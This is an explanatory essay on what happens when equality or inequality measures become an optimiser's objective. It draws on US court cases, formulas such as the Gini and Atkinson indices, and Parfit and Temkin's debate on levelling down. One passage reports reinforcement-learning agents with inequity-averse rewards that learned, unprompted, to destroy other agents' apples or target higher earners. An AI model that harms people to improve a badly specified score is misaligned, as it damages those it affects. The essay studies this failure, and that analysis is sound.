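# Equality and fairness as goals for a powerful optimiser, and the problem of levelling down

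## What it means to give an optimiser the goal of equality

An optimiser is a system that searches the available options for the one that scores best on a stated objective. It may be software that tunes a medical classifier or a future AI system with much wider reach. A government office that applies a formula does roughly the same job by hand. Levelling down means reducing inequality by making some or all people worse off while nobody gains. Judges faced this problem long before software engineers did. An optimiser with the goal "make people equal" can level down because equality concerns the gaps between people, which can close at any level of wellbeing.

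In 1962 Jackson, Mississippi, ran five public swimming pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. That year a federal district court ruled that enforced segregation of the city's recreational facilities violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws. Jackson then desegregated its parks, auditoriums, golf courses and zoo, but not its pools. It closed the four it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the owner, the YMCA, kept running for whites only. Black residents sued to reopen the pools to everyone. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, found no denial of equal protection because the city had closed its pools "to black and white alike". Justice Byron White argued in dissent that closing a service to everyone in order to keep the races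 apart does not treat people alike. He cited the mayor's statement that "we are not going to have any intermingling" and noted that the city was still paying to maintain two of the empty pools.

It is tempting to put all this down to bad faith. Huq (2022), in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*, more or less does: cities withdraw services all the time, and if every withdrawal were suspect they could add services but never cut them, so the wrong in Jackson must lie in the motive. (The majority had refused to strike down a law for its motives alone. Supreme Court decisions of 1976 and 1977 undermined that position, according to Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)*.)

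But a rule of equality can produce the same kind of result without malice. Huq starts from *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), a case about children born abroad to one American parent. The law required an American father to have ten years' physical presence in the United States to pass on his citizenship, but required only one year of an American mother. Luis Ramón Morales-Santana's father was twenty days short of the ten years. The Supreme Court agreed that the difference was unconstitutional, and then applied the ten-year rule to mothers as well. Morales-Santana gained nothing, and the ruling made citizenship harder to get for children of American mothers, though those children had no part in the case. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, had won many of the major victories for gender equality in American law, first as an advocate and then as a judge.

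In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court can deliver equal treatment either by extending a benefit to the excluded class or by withdrawing it from the favoured one. The requirement of equality does not determine which. In *Morales-Santana*, the Court chose by judging what Congress would have preferred. Some legal scholars think that courts have overstated this freedom. Brake (2004), in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, argues for considering what a particular withdrawal expresses and whether it is compatible with equal concern for the people it affects. That may well be right as law, but it adds a second standard to the bare requirement of equality.

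### Objective, feasible set, constraint, proxy

An objective is a rule *U* that gives each outcome *x* a score *U(x)*. The feasible set *F* contains the outcomes that the optimiser can bring about, and the optimiser picks an outcome from *F* with the highest possible score. A constraint is a condition that removes the outcomes that fail it from *F* before the optimiser compares scores.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a health authority that wants to find people at risk of a rare cancer but can afford to screen at most *k* per cent of the population. Among the models that flag no more than *k* per cent, it therefore looks for the one with the highest recall, meaning the one that flags the largest share of the people who will develop the cancer. Recall is the objective, the screening budget is the constraint, and the models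 the authority could build make up the feasible set.

Many arguments about equality are really about which options are feasible. Jackson's council claimed that it could not run integrated pools safely or economically. If that were true, integrated pools would not have been feasible, and closing would have been among the few lawful options left. Justice White did not believe the council. Eight years earlier, in a case from Memphis, the Court had dismissed very similar fears of violence as speculation. Three of the Jackson pools were also already losing a total of about $11,700 a year before any integration, and the city had deliberately kept fees low so that more people could swim.

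A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what people care about. Accuracy is a common proxy, but it can fail badly when a disease is rare. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a cancer that affects fewer than one person in a hundred. A model that tells every patient they are healthy is more than 99 per cent accurate, because accuracy measures the share of correct answers, yet the model misses every cancer.

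An optimiser gives no weight to whatever its objective leaves out. We can describe each outcome by *a*, which the objective measures, and *b*, which is everything else. The score depends on *a* alone, so *U(a, b) = U(a, b′)* for any *b* and *b′*. The optimiser will therefore give up any amount of *b* for the smallest improvement in *a*. Where two outcomes tie on *a*, the objective offers no reason to choose between them, so the choice depends on some accident of the search, such as which option came up first or took the fewest steps. Although no hostility to *b* is involved, someone who needs *b* may find the effect hard to distinguish from hostility.

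A goal of equality defined by the gaps between people does not measure how well anybody lives. If everyone loses five points of wellbeing, each gap stays the same. Inequality measures such as the Gini coefficient use different formulas, and some would change after that loss, but all of them are zero when everyone is equal, however little they have.

Equality can enter an optimisation problem as a constraint or as the objective. In Jackson it was a constraint. The court order ruled out segregated pools, and the council closed the pools because, of the options that complied, closure best suited its own aims. Most group fairness methods in machine learning also treat equality as a constraint. The designer selects a property such as recall, requires it to be equal across demographic groups, and preserves as much accuracy as possible. How much harm such a constraint allows depends on the objective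 paired with it. A council that wanted its residents to swim would have complied by keeping integrated pools open. When equality is itself the objective, no second aim favours better outcomes over worse ones, and the result depends entirely on which options are feasible.

### Equality of what, among whom, and when

To turn "make people equal" into an objective that can be scored, someone has to specify what should be equal, between which people or groups, and over what period.

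Take the quantity first. Two people on the same income are not equally well off if one of them spends half of it on treating an illness. In a classifier the candidates include accuracy, recall, precision (the share of flagged people who really are at risk) and the rate of positive decisions, and when a disease is more common in one group than in another, equalising one of these will usually leave others unequal. The choice can also decide whether a case looks equal at all. Count access to city-run pools, and after the closures Jackson's residents were level at zero. Count access to any pool in town, and white residents still had the YMCA's. (The pool that Black residents had used passed through the YMCA to Jackson State College, a mainly Black institution, which opened it only to its students and their guests.)

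Whether anyone has been levelled down also depends on the quantity being measured. Robert Mathews, the retired postal worker in *Heckler v. Mathews*, complained that he received smaller spousal benefits than a woman in his position would have. Congress had written the statute so that, if he won, the women would lose their advantage and he would get no more money. The U.S. Supreme Court let him sue anyway, reasoning that discrimination itself injures people by marking them as inferior. If that is correct, taking a benefit away from the favoured group can leave someone better off, but only in standing. White thought the opposite had happened in Jackson, where the city closed its pools and so officially declared Black residents unfit company. Measures of money and pool access miss both effects, and it is hard to see what number would capture them.

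An objective that compares groups can also hide inequality between individuals. Suppose one group contains two people with wellbeing of 9 and 1, and a second group contains two people who both have 5. Both groups average 5, so an optimiser told to equalise group averages would have nothing to correct, even though there is a gap of 8 between the best-off and worst-off individuals. Statistics that compare the averages of demographic groups can likewise show perfect equality despite very large differences within each group.

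The period over which equality is measured is easier to overlook. If one person has wellbeing of 10 in youth and 2 in old age, and another has 2 and then 10, they are equal over their whole lives but 8 apart at every moment. *Heckler v. Mathews* is a real example. Congress had kept an old sex-based rule only for people who became eligible for their government pensions before December 1982, which left a gap between men and women who became eligible in 1980 but not between those who became eligible in 1985. The Court upheld the arrangement, largely because it was temporary and protected people who had planned their retirement around the earlier law.

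The software has to compute its score over some quantity, some set of people and some period. If its designers don't specify one of these, it will use a default that quite possibly nobody chose.

### Three people and five options

In this example, an optimiser can choose among five options that affect three people, A, B and C. Their wellbeing is measured on a common scale where more is better.

| Option | A | B | C | Total | Lowest level | Largest gap |
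|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Transfer | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Growth | 20 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 16 |
| Levelled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ruin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The common scale is a big assumption, though a harmless one in a worked example. Adding up a total, or subtracting C's level from A's, makes sense only if a point means the same thing in each life, and nobody can measure whether it does.

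Levelled and Ruin both count as perfect equality. Under Levelled, A and B drop to C's level and C's life does not change. Under Ruin, C also loses, and ends up with half of an already small amount. *Morales-Santana* resembles Levelled, because the children of American fathers stayed where they were and the children of American mothers came down to the same position. Jackson is closer to Ruin if measured by access to city pools. Black residents, who had asked for equality, had one pool before the closures and none afterwards. Dissenting judges in the court below wrote that Black residents had learned they could lose "even segregated public facilities" by protesting. Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" for both patterns in machine learning, where a method may make performance worse for every group or only bring the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served.

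Transfer also takes wellbeing from A and B. They lose five points between them and C gains only three, so two points are lost overall. But because C gains, Transfer is ordinary redistribution rather than levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise object only to losses for the better-served group that do nothing to improve things for anyone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit based his well-known objection to egalitarianism on outcomes like Levelled.

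Economists usually pick out pure loss using the idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from Ruin to Levelled is a Pareto improvement, since all three people gain. So are moving from Levelled back to the Status quo, where A and B gain and C stays at 2, and moving from the Status quo to Growth. Moving from the Status quo to Transfer is not, because A and B lose, and neither is the reverse, because C loses. The test depends only on whether each person is better or worse off than before, so it works even without a common scale for comparing one person's points with another's.

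An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible Pareto improvement on it exists. With all five options open, Growth and Transfer both qualify. C would lose a point in a move from Transfer to Growth, and A and B would lose a great deal in a move the other way. Pareto efficiency does not rank the two options or determine whether C's 4 is acceptable next to A's 20. It also depends on the feasible set, as much as everything else does. If Growth were removed, the Status quo would become Pareto efficient, with C still at 2.

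## What inequality measures reward when they are minimised

Economists mostly use inequality measures to compare countries or years, and for that purpose it does no harm that the formulas don't measure how well anyone lives. But an optimiser that minimises one of these measures can change people's lives, and will do so in whatever way lowers the number.

### Four formulas

Suppose *n* people have levels of wellbeing *x₁* to *xₙ*, with mean *μ*. The simplest measure is the largest gap, also known as the range:

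$$R=\max_i x_i-\min_i x_i$$

It depends on two people only. Anyone between them can rise or fall without moving it, a drawback that *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) notes. The variance brings everyone in by averaging the squared distances from the mean:

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2$$

The Gini coefficient averages the gaps between all pairs of people and divides the result by twice the mean. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls it by far the most popular metric of its kind.

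$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\mu}$$

The Atkinson index has a parameter *e*, greater than zero, which sets how heavily low levels count:

$$A=1-\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\right)^{1-e}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-e}}$$

This version breaks down at *e* = 1, where the index becomes one minus the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. (The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product.)

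Giving everyone the same number of extra points leaves the largest gap and the variance unchanged but lowers the Gini and the Atkinson index. Doubling every level doubles the largest gap and quadruples the variance but leaves the Gini and the Atkinson index unchanged.

Cutting everyone in the Status quo to a tenth of their level, from (10, 8, 2) to (1, 0.8, 0.2), leaves the Gini unchanged but reduces the largest gap from 8 to 0.8. An optimiser that minimises the gap therefore has a reason to shrink everyone's level in proportion, and one that minimises the Gini has no reason to avoid it. The Gini does have the advantage that equal gains for everyone improve the score. Giving each person an extra 100 points lowers it from 0.27 to less than 0.02. Once people are equal, this incentive disappears, because the Gini cannot fall below zero.

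### The example, scored

For the Status quo, the three gaps are 2, 8 and 6, which add up to 16. The Gini formula counts each pair twice, giving 32, and divides by 2*n*²*μ*, which is 2 × 9 × 20/3, or 120. The result is about 0.27. Here are all five options, with *e* = 1 for the Atkinson index:

| Option | Levels | Largest gap | Variance | Gini | Atkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10, 8, 2 | 8 | 11.6 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
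| Transfer | 7, 6, 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Growth | 20, 12, 4 | 16 | 42.7 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Levelled | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruin | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Growth benefits everyone, yet it has the worst score on the first three measures. It scores slightly better than the Status quo on the Atkinson index, because C's share of the total rises from 10 to 11 per cent and the index gives extra weight to the worst off. But Growth still scores worse than Levelled and Ruin on all four measures.

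Levelled and Ruin tie because of how the measures are defined. When everyone is at the same level, every gap is zero and every *xᵢ/μ* is one, so all four measures are zero for both (20, 20, 20) and (1, 1, 1). The one exception is when everyone is at exactly zero, where the Gini and the Atkinson index are undefined because both divide by the mean. An optimiser can still bring everyone arbitrarily close to zero.

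A strict minimiser will also prefer everyone being equally badly off to everyone being well off but slightly unequal. It will choose (1, 1, 1), which has a Gini of 0, over (100, 100, 99), which has a Gini of about 0.002.

### What decides between equal outcomes

Since the measure is no help here, other facts about the situation have to settle which equal outcome the optimiser picks.

One is how far it can raise the worst-off person. Suppose C has an illness that no treatment can relieve, and C's level can never go above 2. Every perfectly equal outcome then leaves all three people at 2 or below, and an optimiser that insists on a score of zero has to bring A and B down. If C could reach 6, then (6, 6, 6) would be available too. It would still only tie with Ruin. (Removing C from the count would be another way to close most of the gap.)

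Cost also matters if the optimiser has a budget or stops at the first perfect score it finds. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) gives an example that ranks six people from lowest to highest and adds up their levels with weights of −10, −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. The result is the sum of all the gaps between them, with each pair counted twice. Giving a point to the worst-off person lowers the sum by 10, and so does taking a point from the best-off person. The paper presents the formula as a way of giving priority to disadvantaged people, and it works that way when the optimiser has something to hand out. But if destroying a point at the top costs less than creating one at the bottom, the optimiser will destroy one. Destroying usually does cost less. For example, a council can close a swimming pool for far less than it would spend on building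 one.

Minimising inequality is safe in some settings. *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics* (2021) describes growing interest in the Gini coefficient among people who plan relief operations. If an agency must deliver all of a fixed stock of supplies, the lowest possible Gini means equal shares of the whole stock. This is safe because the agency must deliver everything. If the planning software could leave stock in the warehouse, a tiny equal ration for each village would score as well as a full one.

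Some modellers have avoided the problem simply because the Gini formula is not linear. In *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024), the researchers could not fit it into their linear model of an electricity system, so they calculated 4,176 Gini coefficients afterwards to compare the finished designs. Used this way, the coefficient only describes outcomes that some other objective selected.

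### The transfer principle

Economists usually want an inequality measure to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. Measured inequality should fall when a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one narrows the gap between them and changes nothing else, and it should rise when the transfer goes the other way. The variance, the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index all satisfy the principle. The gap between the richest and poorest people satisfies it only in part, because a transfer between two people in the middle leaves that gap unchanged.

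The principle compares only outcomes with the same total, so it doesn't apply to the move from Status quo to Levelled, which destroys 14 points and transfers none. The option called Transfer amounts to two steps, and the principle covers only the first. In that step, A gives three points to C, which produces (7, 8, 5) and lowers the Gini from 0.27 to 0.10. In the second, B loses two points that nobody receives, which produces (7, 6, 5) and lowers the Gini again, to 0.07. If (7, 8, 5) were on the list of options, an optimiser that minimised the Gini would still choose (7, 6, 5) over it.

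Combining the transfer principle with indifference to scale produces a preference for waste, although the principle alone does not. If A alone gains ten points, the Status quo, (10, 8, 2), becomes (20, 8, 2). We can reach the same outcome in two steps. Multiplying everyone's level by 1.5 gives (15, 12, 3) and leaves any relative measure, such as the Gini, unchanged. We then move four points from B to A and one point from C to A. Both transfers go from poorer to richer, so by the transfer principle both raise inequality. A's gain must therefore count as a rise in inequality, even though it took nothing from anybody.

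The argument also works for measures that stay the same when everyone gains the same amount. The first step is then to add the same amount to everyone instead of multiplying, and the second is to transfer from the others to A.

### The best-off test

This means we can test any objective by checking whether its score falls when the best-off person gains and everyone else stays at the same level. (For an inequality measure, the score is the negative of the measure, so it falls when inequality rises.) If the score falls, an optimiser with that objective will undo the gain whenever it can do so without other losses. Undoing the gain raises the score by a definite amount, so the optimiser will also accept other losses up to that amount.

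Minimising the Gini coefficient can hurt the people whom equality was supposed to help. If A, B and C have 20, 8 and 2 points, the Gini is 0.40. If they have 10, 8 and 0, it is 0.37, which counts as an improvement. An optimiser minimising the Gini would therefore take C's last two points if that were the only way to cancel A's ten-point gain.

All four measures fail the test, because each one rises when only the highest income rises. The largest gap widens, and the variance rises because the best-off person is already above the mean. Lambert and Lanza (2003), in *The Effect on Inequality of Changing One or Two Incomes*, proved the result for a very wide class of measures that includes the Gini and the Atkinson index. They used the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on up. When the highest income rises, everyone else's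 share shrinks, so the curve drops, and any measure that counts a lower curve as more unequal has to go up.

The hardest test for an objective is a gain to the best-off person. If the objective satisfies the transfer principle and its score never falls when that person gains, it never falls when anyone does. Giving a point to a poorer person, C, is the same as giving it to the best-off person, A, and then transferring it from A to C. The principle counts that transfer as an improvement, so a gain for C always scores at least as well as the same gain for A.

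The indices differ in how they treat gains for people below the top. Lambert and Lanza show that each index has a dividing line, with gains for people below the line reducing measured inequality and gains for people above the line increasing it. For the Gini in a large population, the line is a fraction (1 + *G*)/2 of the way up the ranking, so with a Gini of 0.3, a gain for anyone in the top 35 per cent increases measured inequality. As the population becomes more equal, the line moves down towards the middle, until gains for nearly half the people count against the optimiser.

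For the Atkinson index, the income above which a raise adds to measured inequality depends on *e*. Lambert and Lanza use an example of five people with incomes of 200, 500, 800, 1,100 and 2,400 dollars. At *e* = 1 this threshold is the mean, 1,000 dollars. At *e* = 3.5 it is 482 dollars, so a raise for the second-poorest person counts as an increase in inequality. Someone who increases *e* out of concern for the poor therefore gets an objective that penalises gains for almost everyone except the very poorest.

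The same paper examines how much money can be lost in a transfer before inequality stops falling. The loss can exceed the amount taken from the richer person. At *e* = 2, taking a dollar from the person on 1,100 lowers the index even if the person on 500, the intended recipient, also loses up to 52 cents.

Other objectives can avoid rewarding levelling down. Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, gives the same score however much the best-off person gains. Total wellbeing minus a weighted gap also avoids rewarding it if the weight is small enough.

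### Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion

Perhaps the fault lies in minimising inequality and nothing else. A person who dislikes inequality usually likes money too, and Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wrote down a utility function for such a person. They wanted to explain why people in laboratory games often share and punish when selfish players would do neither. For player *i*, with payoff *xᵢ*, the utility is:

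$$U_i=x_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

The weight *α* applies to being behind others and *β* to being ahead of them. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *α* is at least as large as *β*, since people tend to mind being behind more than being ahead. The player compares their own payoff with those of others and is indifferent to gaps between two other people.

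When a player is ahead of everyone, one more dollar adds 1 to the player's payoff and 1 to each gap, so utility changes by 1 − *β*. With *β* = 0.5 in a two-player game, the player is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it to the other. With *β* = 1, the player is just as happy to throw the dollar away, and above 1 the player prefers to. Fehr and Schmidt found this "very implausible" and required *β* to be less than 1. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) still uses the same limit.

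Estimates of *β* from behaviour can fall inside the limit. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the weights for the language model Gemma from its play in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *β* was about 0.54 and *α* about 0.45. With those weights, the model would give the other player a dollar to reduce its own advantage, but would not destroy a dollar to do so. These estimates come from one model in one game, though, and the limit is only an assumption about what people are like. A programmer could set *β* to 3. If we treat wellbeing as the payoff, A's utility in the Status quo would then be −5, and A would prefer Levelled, where it would be 2.

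The limit also protects only a player's own gains. When somebody else is ahead and gains a point, player *i*'s utility falls by *α*/(*n* − 1), so any *α* above zero fails the test. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper bound on *α*. A player who is behind in a two-player game will give up one dollar to cut the other's payoff by (1 + *α*)/*α* dollars, which is 1.25 dollars when *α* is 4, and they thought some people have weights that high. C's utility is 2 − 7*α* in the Status quo and 1 under Ruin. So with any *α* above one-seventh, C would choose Ruin, losing half of what C has to bring the others down.

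People also level down in the ultimatum game. Fehr and Schmidt report that responders frequently reject low offers, which leaves both players with nothing. There is a case for this behaviour, because proposers who expect low offers to be rejected offer more. In almost every study, the great majority of offers are between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum. An optimiser that sets outcomes directly has nobody to deter, so its levelling down makes some people worse off without encouraging anyone to share.

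### Learning agents with this utility

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind gave Fehr and Schmidt's utility to software agents that learn by trial and error. Five agents played in a simple grid world, where each earned one point for every apple it collected. Because rewards arrived at different moments, each agent compared running totals in which older rewards counted for progressively less. The researchers got their strongest results with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05.

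(That *β* looks very safe, but the running total complicates things. While an agent stays ahead, a single apple keeps adding to the penalty until it fades. If a fraction *f* of the total survives each step, the penalties for one apple add up to about *β*/(1 − *f*), which passes 1 once *f* is above 0.95. A small weight in the code can therefore be a large one in effect.)

In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply. Ordinary selfish learners failed to cooperate. When all five agents were penalised for being ahead of the others, two of them consistently did the cleaning and the group collected far more apples. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many, and a penalty for being behind worked better. Even a single agent with this penalty could keep the others from overharvesting by firing a beam that took 1 point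 from itself and 50 from its target. The group scored more than selfish learners did, but the points lost to the beam cancelled a large part of the gain. Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating "grossly inefficient".

The utility did help, and the punishment in Harvest had a purpose. In a small game in the paper's appendix, it had none. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. The poorer agent gained nothing by pressing it. Selfish agents did not press the button, but envious ones did. This is a plain case of levelling down, which the agents learned from the utility function without anyone asking for it.

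Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, later found related problems in Harvest, one of the larger games. They gave five of the ten agents 1.5 points per apple and the other five 0.5, so an agent could fall behind even when everyone behaved equally well. With the inequity-averse utility, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners took the remaining apples. This looks more like a failure to learn than a strategy, since it did nothing to close the gap. Under a different rule, which penalised agents for departing from equal rewards, both groups fired their beams equally often, but the high earners were hit more. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were aiming at them to narrow the gap.

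Their remedy is to compare agents by how well each has done relative to the range of its own past rewards. In their experiments, this removed the targeting and made both groups more cooperative. But it changes who counts as ahead while keeping the same form of penalty, so an agent that is behind on the new scale can still improve its score by pushing another agent down.

Researchers still use the 2018 design as a point of comparison. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tests it alongside other social preferences and notes that inequity aversion "cares about differences rather than levels". The paper also reports the opposite problem, that the settings with the highest total return often left one agent with almost nothing. It therefore reports the lowest agent's return and chooses between settings using both total return and Nash welfare, which is based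 on the product of everyone's returns.

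## The levelling-down objection and the replies to it

If a learning agent destroys its neighbour's apples and gains nothing by it, anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems committed to finding something good in the result, because the gap between them has closed. This seems to be so even though the obvious explanation for the agent's behaviour is a badly written objective. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) is the best-known statement of this difficulty. Parfit, a British philosopher, gave it as a lecture at the University of Kansas in November 1991.

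The lecture leaves aside cases where some people deserve more than others or have a special claim to what they hold. It also assumes that gaining one unit is an equal benefit whether someone rises from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100. The same applies to the three-person example.

### Telic and deontic equality

Parfit distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians (from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal) believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Many limit this to people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. Inequality can also cause envy and conflict and put some people in the power of others, but a person can object to these effects without being a telic egalitarian.

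Parfit isolates the telic view, that inequality is bad in itself, by imagining a Divided World in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half its people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists, so the inequality has no effects. In the alternative, everyone is at 140, which lowers the average from 150. Someone who still prefers the second world because it is equal holds the telic view. If inequality is bad in itself, it is hard to see why it should matter when or where people live, so it is also bad that Inca peasants were worse off than people are today.

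Deontic egalitarians think that we should sometimes aim for equality, but for a reason other than improving the outcome, usually justice. They object to how someone produced an inequality, and they see no injustice in an inequality that nobody could have prevented. For example, if some people are born healthier than others and nothing can change this, a telic egalitarian can still regret the inequality itself, while a deontic egalitarian can regret only its effects.

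The telic principle compares people only with one another so, as Parfit points out, it gives no reason to prefer everyone being equally well off to everyone being equally badly off. Levelled and Ruin therefore tie under this principle, whatever formula is chosen. "Pure" egalitarians, who care only about equality, would have to accept the tie. Most people also think it is better for people to be better off, and Parfit calls those who hold both beliefs pluralists.

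### The objection in six steps

Parfit's argument against the telic view breaks down like this:

1. It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. If so, the disappearance of an inequality is in one way a change for the better, however it happens.
3. An inequality can disappear because the better-off lose and nobody gains.
4. That loss would then be in one way a change for the better.
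5. But a change that is worse for some people and better for nobody is not better in any way.
6. So inequality is not in itself bad.

Parfit's starkest example is removing the eyes of everyone who can see, without giving them to anyone else. This would eliminate one natural inequality, so by step 4 it would be in one way an improvement. Parfit thinks many people will find that impossible to believe.

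Parfit is much less troubled by redistributing eyes. Suppose that everyone is born as a twin, that one twin in each pair is blind, and that surgeons always move one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. He is inclined to think this policy justified, even though newborn babies cannot consent. The policy resembles Transfer rather than Levelled, because the blind twin gains.

The objection depends on step 5 in its full strength, so the critic has to claim that there is nothing good at all about blinding people. Saying that it is wrong, or that it makes things worse overall, would not be enough, since a pluralist can agree with both. Parfit thought the objection had great force but did not call it decisive.

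### Priority to the worse-off

Parfit offers the priority view, also called prioritarianism, as an alternative to telic equality. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit compares this to the way people high up a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived further down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at 2 matters a great deal because 2 is a low level, and it would matter just as much if nobody else were at 10.

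On this view, the misfortunes of the better-off are not good in any way, so the objection does not apply. A prioritarian can also agree with egalitarians about the Divided World. Moving everyone to 140 gives 40 points to each person in the worse-off half and takes 60 from each person in the better-off half, so the move is an improvement if a point for the worse-off half counts for more than one and a half times as much as a point for the better-off half. Written as a formula, the view is a sum of benefits in which each benefit has less weight the better off its recipient is, and such a sum never ranks Levelled above the Status quo.

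A leading defender of telic equality, Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, finds the priority view plausible in its own right but denies that it is a kind of egalitarianism. A prioritarian will accept an enormous increase in inequality for a slight gain to the worst-off. Temkin compares a population split between levels 20 and 10 with one split between 2,000 and 1,000. Many people would rather have the second, he says, yet an egalitarian has to admit that its inequality is worse, with a gap of 1,000 instead of 10. (The Gini coefficient is the same for both, so this is also a judgement about how to measure inequality.)

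The priority view may also leave something good about levelling down. One prioritarian score is the geometric mean of everyone's wellbeing, which by definition of the Atkinson index at *e* = 1 equals the ordinary mean multiplied by one minus the index. Levelling down raises the second factor but lowers the first by a larger proportion, so the score falls. Whether levelling down is still "better in one respect" depends on whether each factor in the formula is a respect in which outcomes can be better, which the arithmetic doesn't determine.

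### The Slogan

Temkin traces the appeal of step 5 to a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless there is someone for whom it is worse or better in some respect. Without the words "in any respect", the Slogan would show only that levelling down is not an improvement overall, and most egalitarians never thought it was.

Temkin finds the same principle behind many other arguments. Economists rely on it when they treat passing up any Pareto improvement as plainly irrational. Robert Nozick seems to rely on it in his defence of free exchange. In his example, basketball fans each choose to pay Wilt Chamberlain twenty-five cents to watch him play, and he becomes rich. Nozick argues that no one can complain, because everyone else still has their legitimate share.

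Temkin's first counterexample involves people who do not yet exist. One generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Waiting makes the parents slightly worse off and lets their children have much better lives. But children conceived later would be different people. The children born under the first policy would never have existed under the second, so the first policy is not worse for them, and it is better for the parents. The Slogan therefore implies that the first policy cannot be worse in any respect, which Temkin thinks is surely wrong.

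A defender of the Slogan can reply that it applies only when the same people exist in both outcomes. Temkin's second case meets that condition. In one afterlife, saints fare well and sinners fare badly, as each group deserves. In another, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, yet many people would think it worse in at least one way.

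The philosopher John Broome answers that the second afterlife *is* worse for somebody, because suffering an injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin is unconvinced, because the saints may live in a separate heaven and never hear of the sinners, or may hear of them and be pleased. He also imagines a world with only sinners, who fare better than saints would deserve to. If that is unjust, the injustice is hardly bad for the sinners. Broome replies that desert only determines how people should fare relative to one another, so a world with only sinners contains no injustice. The argument then depends on what punishment is for, and people who reject retribution will not find the example very persuasive.

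Temkin argues more generally that the Slogan confuses what is good for a person with what makes an outcome good. Three theories of personal good might connect the two, but he thinks none of them supports the critic of equality. If only conscious experience has value, then justice and freedom have no value of their own, which few people accept. If people's good consists in getting what they most deeply want, then levelling down would be good for those who deeply want equality. And if some things are good for people whatever they feel or want, the critic cannot assume that equality is not one of them.

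Some philosophers have defended the Slogan. Ramsay (2005) argues that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood in terms of how they affect people, while equality of outcome cannot, so a believer in the Slogan gives up much less than Temkin claims. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) rests the objection instead on a distinction between ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way and ideals that do not. Parfit concluded that the Slogan has less force than the levelling-down objection and cannot be used to strengthen it. He rejected retribution, but he did not think "it would have been good for no one" was an adequate reason to deny that Hitler should have suffered.

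The Slogan is also awkward for prioritarians, a point Temkin takes from the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson. Prioritarians think that giving a benefit to a badly-off person improves the outcome more than giving the same benefit to a well-off one. Since both would gain equally, the extra improvement is not extra good for anybody. So a person who rejects equality because they think all value must be value for someone has a reason to reject priority too.

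Temkin shows that step 5 is not self-evident, so we can't simply assume it when arguing against an ideal we dislike. His argument doesn't make step 4 attractive, though, and many people will still find step 4 harder to believe than any part of the argument for it.

### Better in one respect, worse overall

Egalitarians usually reply by accepting step 4 and arguing that it does not defeat their view. Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but that we should still not blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters. Other ideals also have unacceptable implications when taken alone. Someone who cared only about justice would refuse to jail an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives, and someone who cared only about the sum of benefits would torture an innocent person if enough others gained a little.

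*Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) describes a less common version of the objection, on which telic egalitarians must believe that we sometimes *ought* to reduce inequality even though nobody benefits. This version matters most for an optimiser, because an optimiser acts on its total score. The standard reply is pluralism, which adds a term for wellbeing to the objective, so that the loss to A and B can outweigh the gain in equality.

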